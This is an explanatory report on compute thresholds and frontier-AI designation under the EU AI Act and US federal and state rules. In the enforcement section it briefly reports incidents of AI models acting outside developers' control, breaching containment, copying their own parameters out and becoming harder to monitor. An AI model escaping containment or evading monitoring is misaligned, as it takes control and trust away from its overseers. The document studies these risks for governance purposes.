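# Compute thresholds and the designation of frontier AI developers

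## What a compute threshold measures and why regulators use one

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or an agreement. A developer that uses more operations than this to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on duties that most of the industry does not have, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California and New York. Designation is a broader term for any legal or agreed step that places a particular model or company under special duties, whether or not that step depends on a count of operations.

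*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which by June 2025 had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. Because such a list is short and names the companies at the front of the field, it also raises the question of whether it could be used to decide who slows down when several competing developers would each like the others to.

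Regulators want to bind the few developers whose models could do great harm, say by helping someone build a biological weapon, before that harm is visible and without putting every start-up and university laboratory through the same procedure. The direct way would be to look at what each model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn this only after training, or even after release. So regulators look for a quantity that is available earlier and tracks capability well enough to sort by. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares one quantity with one value. Such rules are common. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision, for example, although slightly smaller banks can also do harm.

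### Operations, training and inference

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 over a week. At full speed, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to reach the European threshold.

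A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch. Post-training is any later training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference is running the finished model, which also takes some computation for every answer. The thresholds concern only training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

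When European legislators drafted the AI Act, including post-training hardly changed a model's compute total. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of it, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind, a developer with a stake in how compute is counted. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) guessed that fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, they put post-training at about 20 per cent of the compute budget. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning and inference compute have both become more important relative to pre-training since the first rules appeared.

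### Two ways to estimate the total

Nobody needs to tally the operations one at a time. For a language model the usual estimate takes two figures, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the reasoning behind the six. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. Here is the sum for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and then for one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

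6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

These examples roughly correspond to two models in Meta's Llama 3 family, and the second result matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The smaller model is below both thresholds, at 63 per cent of the European one. The larger is at almost four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

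The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. The choice of N can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24, far below the European threshold. Using all 400 billion by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and lead the developer to report the model unnecessarily.

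The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent utilisation, for 90 days:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. It falls well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs, which puts the estimate of the run's compute between 4.7 and 7.8 × 10^25. Anywhere in that range, the run is above the European threshold and below the American one. This cluster would reach 10^25 after about two weeks and 10^26 after about 145 days.

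One can check the two methods against each other on the large Llama model. Meta reports that in one configuration 16,384 chips each performed about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41 per cent of peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 67 days without interruptions, a plausible length for such a run. The methods generally agree less closely. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean of the two.

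A factor of 1.4 is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds, and it matters only for a model close to one of them. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers accept any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A model with an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore be on either side of the European threshold. Outsiders' estimates are much less certain. When a developer publishes the relevant details, Epoch AI considers its estimate accurate to within a factor of three either way. When it has to guess the hardware and training time, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, the factor is about 31, a range wide enough to include both thresholds.

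### What goes into the count

The formulas leave open which computation belongs to the model. The Commission starts from a broad principle, that developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then adds particulars. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, the work of generating all 100 counts. If it merges several sets of trained parameters, the training of each set counts. On the other side, developers may leave out:

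- safety tests and other evaluations;
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something;
- the training of separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate, a technique known as distillation.

The last exemption is large. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3 models in post-training. Under the European guidelines, which came a year later, the compute used to generate private examples for the 70-billion-parameter model would count towards that model's total, but the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model would not, at least if one treats the arrangement as distillation.

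Heim and Koessler wanted a narrower count that covered only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance describes pre-training, that fine-tuning usually made up around 1 per cent of total compute and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that measuring afresh each time would be a heavy burden. The second reason has since become much weaker. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, a form of post-training, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If that happens, a count of pre-training alone would miss most of the compute, so the Commission's broader rule seems safer, even though it is harder to apply.

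The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out developers' preferences. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which benefit from a low and simple compute count. The brief would exclude abandoned versions of a model and calculations repeated only to save memory. It also proposes that developers report only the best variant of each underlying model in a fixed period, such as six months. The Commission agreed that the repeated calculations should be excluded.

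### The case for compute as a filter

Policy researchers at GovAI and elsewhere developed the argument for this measure in 2023 and 2024. Heim and Koessler gave the fullest early account of it, though governments were already acting on it by then. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

Compute thresholds rely on a link between compute and capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, cite 231 language models among which larger training runs reached lower losses. Models with lower loss tend to have broader abilities, and broader abilities create more ways to do damage. None of these three correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call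 compute a very crude proxy for risk. Evidence of capable models that fall below the threshold has accumulated since.

Compute's advantage over better proxies is mostly convenience, which matters a lot to a regulator. It is a single number, and two people with the same facts will calculate about the same figure. It also has an early "determination time", Bommasani and colleagues' term for the moment at which a quantity can first be known. A developer has to estimate compute before training starts, if only to budget for it, whereas test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. Erben and colleagues think that developers typically know that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main pre-training begins. Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft during training, are of little use if the developer finds out only afterwards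 that they applied.

A compute threshold also in effect exempts most academic work and most small or young companies, because they cannot afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they thought rather optimistic. At the same hourly price, chips like those in the example above, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would cost about $12.5 million and $125 million. The exemption weakens as chips improve, since the same money buys more operations every year.

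Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer might tune a model to score badly on a particular test and lose little by it, but if it cuts the training compute and changes nothing else, it gets a weaker model. However, developers keep finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Heim and Koessler fairly treat this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but it still means that a model that would once have exceeded the threshold now falls below it.

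For these reasons Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an "initial filter". They argue that a developer whose model exceeds the threshold should have to notify the authorities and have the model evaluated, and that the evaluation should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical of compute thresholds but reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a threshold should not stand alone and that, if lawmakers use one at all, it may work best as a first screen that takes little effort to apply.

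### Models, companies and clusters

A rule can pick out a model, a company or a computing cluster. The European threshold applies to models. A company takes on duties as the provider of a particular model, and its other models may be free of them. California also tests the company itself, placing heavier duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Bommasani and colleagues warn that company size alone would be a poor guide. The Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models with a small organisation, while a size test would cover big firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

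A cluster rule applies to hardware regardless of how its owner uses it, so its threshold is set in operations per second. Executive Order 14110 also asked for reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 20,000-chip cluster in the example above has a peak speed of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of that threshold, but it can train a model with six times the compute of the European threshold in 90 days. A cluster exactly at the order's threshold, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Several proposals for international treaties set limits on both training runs and clusters, and the lowest cluster limit compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is 16 H100 chips.

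A model or company can come under frontier AI rules in three ways. The first is automatic designation when it crosses a compute threshold, which is predictable and takes little work. The second is an official decision, which lets a regulator consider the particular case, including test results and numbers of users, but takes more work and leaves more room for dispute. The AI Act combines these two. The third is voluntary agreement. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British government published in May 2024 around the AI summit in Seoul, companies take on duties by agreeing to them. The commitments describe the models they cover by their capability relative to the most advanced ones, and they place no duties on a company that does not sign, regardless of how much compute it uses.

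### Who does the counting

In principle, someone other than the developer could check the figures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that chips are physical objects that people can identify, count and track, and a large training run occupies a building full of them for weeks. Companies that rent out data centres already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic, at least for billing. Ansari reports that software using such signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tried the method on a customer who is disguising the work. A cloud company can also monitor only its own machines. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, so no outside data-centre operator could have confirmed the figure.

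In practice, developers mostly supply the reported figures themselves. Ansari examined the European, American and British arrangements and found that none has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. Bommasani and colleagues see a warning in an earlier AI rule in New York, which let companies decide whether it applied to them. A great many decided that it did not. Erben and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. If a developer has to report both the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate, the regulator can ask about a wide gap between them, or about a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Both estimates still rely on numbers from the developer, but outsiders can measure the model's performance once it is available.

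## How the EU designates models with systemic risk

The European Union's procedure also starts from a figure that the developer supplies. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts heavier duties on the developer of any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model enters this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it belongs there. The Act uses the word "designation" only for the Commission's decision, so a developer can have all these duties even if the Commission has never designated its model.

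EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave companies more time to prepare for some of the rules, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Omnibus did not change how the Act classifies models. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages show the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which labels anything the Omnibus added or changed, and neither article has any such labels.

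An invented example helps in following the steps. Suppose a company plans a language model with 100 billion active parameters and 14 trillion training tokens. By the formula in the previous section, pre-training will take

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

That is 84 per cent of the way to the European threshold, before any post-training.

### The line at 10^23

A model must first be "general-purpose", which the Act defines as showing significant generality, performing a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and being suitable for building into other products. Because companies cannot easily test a model against this definition, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative criterion. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

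The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 floating-point operations. This is consistent with the formula, by which a model of that size would reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The example model reaches 10^23 after 1.2 per cent of its pre-training, which would be within the first day of a two-month run.

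The Commission allows for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A large model that only transcribes speech may not be general enough to qualify, while a model below the threshold may be. The duties at this level are fairly light. The provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

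These rules apply only if the model reaches the EU market. Supplying it there in the course of business counts, even for free, and an open release can count too. The Commission also counts internal use if the model is essential to a product or service that the company offers to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. The Act does not cover models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. It is less clear whether the Act covers an unreleased model that a laboratory uses to write its own software and run its own experiments.

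### High-impact capabilities and the line at 10^25

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable tools such as benchmarks. The Commission reads this as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. This threshold does not rise automatically, but the Commission can change it, and its summary of the rules, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes it as under review.

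The Commission does not apply the articles quite as they are written. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission if their model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. Read literally, the article would require notification from a company whose model matched the frontier with 6 × 10^24 operations. However, the Commission says it does not expect providers below 10^25 to notify it or meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, the amount of compute determines who notifies, and capability matters mainly when a provider disputes its model's classification or the Commission examines a model below the threshold.

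### What "cumulative" means

Article 51 refers to the cumulative compute used for training. The previous section set out what the guidelines include and leave out. For the example model, the count might run as follows:

- pre-training: 8.4 × 10^24;
- generating private synthetic training data: 0.4 × 10^24;
- reinforcement learning: 1.5 × 10^24;
- total: 1.03 × 10^25.

So the model crosses the threshold during post-training, by only 3 per cent. If the company had made the synthetic data publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them would not count. The total would then be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, although the model would be equally capable. The permitted 30 per cent error could put either total on either side of the threshold, so a cautious company would notify the Commission in both cases.

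"Cumulative" also applies over time. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model, including work others do on the provider's behalf. If the company adds 3 × 10^24 operations of further training a year later and sells the result under a new name, it still counts legally as the old model, now with a total of 1.33 × 10^25 operations. The Commission admits that it adopted this rule because it had no better boundary. Providers change their models all the time, and nobody has a good test for when a changed model becomes a new one.

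A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Because later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, the Commission accepts that this deadline may also apply to versions released now, and that outsiders may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether it does. A company could keep improving an old base model with large amounts of reinforcement learning and have until that date to comply for every version. This option becomes more attractive as post-training takes up more of the compute, but it ends when the deadline passes.

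### Notice, and the case for an exception

The company must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. It usually becomes known before the model meets the condition, because the Commission expects the company to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins. The two weeks begin before training if the company budgeted for the reinforcement learning from the start, or when it decides to add the reinforcement learning if it does so only after pre-training.

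The notification must include the information showing that the requirement is met. Providers send it through EU SEND, a European Commission platform that keeps the exchange confidential.

When it notifies the Commission, the company may argue that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics", even though it meets the requirement. The Commission looks for evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The example company has a reasonable case, since its model took much less compute than Meta's largest model did in 2024, and the most advanced models have improved considerably since then.

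However, the notice may be due before the model exists, when the company has no test results and can offer only forecasts. The Commission therefore says that it may consider later information, and that its decision may set conditions for reconsidering the question.

Safeguards will generally not help a company avoid the systemic-risk category. Training a model to refuse questions about making pathogens may reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but in the Commission's view a model with acceptable systemic risk still has systemic risk. The company would need to show that the model presents no systemic risk with the safeguards removed. This seems the right reading, because a company that could avoid the category through its safeguards would also avoid the duty to test whether they work.

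The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported, and the model then stays in the category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and a successful argument ends them only from the day the Commission accepts it, so a provider gains little by arguing merely to win time. A provider whose arguments are rejected can go to court, which a later section covers.

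### Designation by decision

The Commission can also act without a notice. If it learns of a model with systemic risk that the provider should have reported, it may designate the model itself. It can do the same with a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after what the Act calls a qualified alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It then applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

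- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, duration and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and scalable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
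- the number of registered end users.

According to the recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the text, the Commission should make "an overall assessment" of these criteria. The criteria come with no score or formula, and the Commission may amend the list. For AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission has said that autonomy and tool use can determine whether a model is designated.

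This route exists for models that the compute count misses. Suppose the example company distils its model into a smaller one that takes 2 × 10^24 operations to train. The original model's training is exempt from the count, so the smaller model is at only a fifth of the threshold and the company does not have to notify the Commission. If 20,000 European businesses register to use the smaller model and it performs nearly as well as the original, the Commission could designate it for both its reach and its capability. But the Commission would first have to notice the model and gather the evidence, whereas above the threshold the provider has to notify the Commission.

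The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026, so the panel has been able to issue alerts for only about half a year. An alert does not bind the Commission, which still decides whether to designate a model.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision at the earliest. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. For example, the provider of a model designated on 1 March 2027 could apply from 1 September, and if the Commission refused on 1 December, it could apply again from June 2028. This timetable applies only to models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII, and there is no fixed date for reassessing a model classified through the compute threshold.

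The Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list should include the models that crossed the threshold and those the Commission has designated.

### Companies that modify another company's model

Many companies train existing models further for their own purposes, and treating them all as providers would extend providers' obligations to thousands of firms. The Commission treats such a company as a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

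Training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25, which would cost some $16 million at the prices and utilisation in the previous section. A company that spent $20 million on fine-tuning the model would therefore become a provider and would probably take on the duties for systemic risk, but a company that spent $1 million would not become a provider.

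If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4 million. For other general-purpose models, it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $40,000. A company modifying a closed model may therefore face a much lower limit than one modifying an open model whose maker has published its training compute.

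The Commission says that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's compute, and that the rule is mainly meant for future ones. Its weakness is that a modification can be dangerous even if it takes little compute. Fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk, but a company reading the guidelines would not expect the change to make it a provider.

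### The duties and the Code of Practice

The provider of a model with systemic risk has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider and, under Article 55, four more:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the EU, from development through to use;
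- to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions large risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission counts serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems. Providers of open models get some relief from the ordinary duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

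Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, provides much of the missing detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models have systemic risk. Under Commitment 8, for instance, a provider has to assign four responsibilities within the company (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

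Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet the duties whether or not they sign. The Commission and the member states have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that does not sign has to explain what it does instead and why that is adequate, and the Commission judges the explanation.

By August 2025, when the duties took effect, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported at the time that Meta refused to sign. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had an interest in lighter rules, and its refusal did not release it from Article 55. The early signatories also included many small firms with no model near 10^25 operations, so a signature does not show that a company has a model with systemic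 risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. It told signatories that it would assume good faith if they had not yet put the whole Code into practice. But it expected them to notify it without further delay, which it called straightforward.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), the office can demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Those measures can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage gives the higher figure when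 turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reported that Commission officials expected to continue their technical talks with companies and to use formal powers only where talks were not enough. The AI Office first used those powers within weeks, sending formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with the EU and saw the process from their side. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did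 not say which companies had received them.

In the autumn, after incidents in which AI models had acted outside their developers' control, the Commission sent more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time naming them in public. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November. Officials asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. They also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

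### Who has notified, and whether the Commission has designated anyone

The Commission explains in detail how to notify it of a model, but does not name anyone who has done so. Neither its August announcement on enforcement nor its November notice on the panel mentions a notified model, a designation under Article 52 or the list that article requires. As of early December 2026, the official record contains no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model by decision, and gives the public no way to look up which models are in the category.

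Models with systemic risk certainly exist. Epoch AI's June 2025 count shows this, although some of the models in it may never have reached the EU market and many came out early enough to have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office must also have a working list of its own, because Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 in August. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about risk assessment and security suggest that both are on it. The public list should include models that crossed the threshold as well as designated ones, so a lack of designations would not explain why there is no such list. Trade secrets might explain why some models were left out, but they are unlikely to explain why none are named.

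In 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine". This status is easy to confuse with the designation of a model with systemic risk, but it comes from a different law. It applies to a service with a great many users in the EU and does not indicate the compute or capabilities of the models behind it.

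Without a public list, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has failed to notify or has successfully argued for an exception. The AI Office may learn of unreported models through a confidential channel it has opened for whistleblowers at AI companies, or through another for firms that build on their models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

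Martino Lena objects more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing terms, including "frontier", that providers still partly define. The objection applies more to Article 55, under which a provider chooses its tests and decides when it has tested enough, than to the threshold, since the law fixes the number and the Commission has said what to count. Even for the threshold, the Commission has not said publicly that it has checked any company's compute estimate.

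## How US federal and state rules define a covered developer

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a presidential order that has since been revoked. State legislators copied the figure both before and after the revocation. Most also added a test of the developer's size or spending, so the number of operations alone rarely determines a company's duties.

### The federal reporting rule and its end

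In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, general models powerful enough to threaten national security. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

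Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. California and New York later adopted the 10^26 threshold but not the biological one.

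In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months, and any cluster above the order's limit. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposal existed only to carry out the order, and it has never taken effect.

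An export rule with the same threshold was even more short-lived. The Biden administration issued it in its last days, in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters (or "weights") of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

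### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature had meanwhile tried to attach much heavier duties to the same compute threshold. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as copied in the AGORA database of AI policy, defines a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

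The cost test would hardly have mattered at first. At the hourly price and utilisation in the first section, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, so a model just above the compute threshold would have met both tests. But if computing became half as expensive, a developer would need 1.6 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. Cheaper chips would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold automatically. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million would have changed only with inflation.

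Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut everything down, including the training. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If the compute cost $125 million, the maximum penalties would have been $12.5 million and $37.5 million.

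Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes his argument that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, whose doubts about compute thresholds appear in the first section.

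The objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to the law Newsom signed a year later, which kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. That law has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no compulsory audit. Newsom's change of mind probably had more to do with these lighter duties than with anything in the definition.

### SB 53's two kinds of developer

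California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The Act, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner.

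The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. But the definition is only two sentences long and does not settle the questions that take up much of the European guidelines, such as whether to count compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger "parent" model.

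The definition of a frontier developer is vague about companies that fine-tune someone else's frontier model. Training the finished model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the company doing the fine-tuning has used only a little. On the most natural reading, that company has no duties until its own compute passes 10^26 operations, whereas the European guidelines set the limit at a third of the original model's compute.

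All frontier developers have some duties, whatever their revenue, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk.

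Large frontier developers have three further duties:

- to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks;
- to summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report;
- to send the state a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

The last of these reaches models that a company has not released, on which the European rules are less clear.

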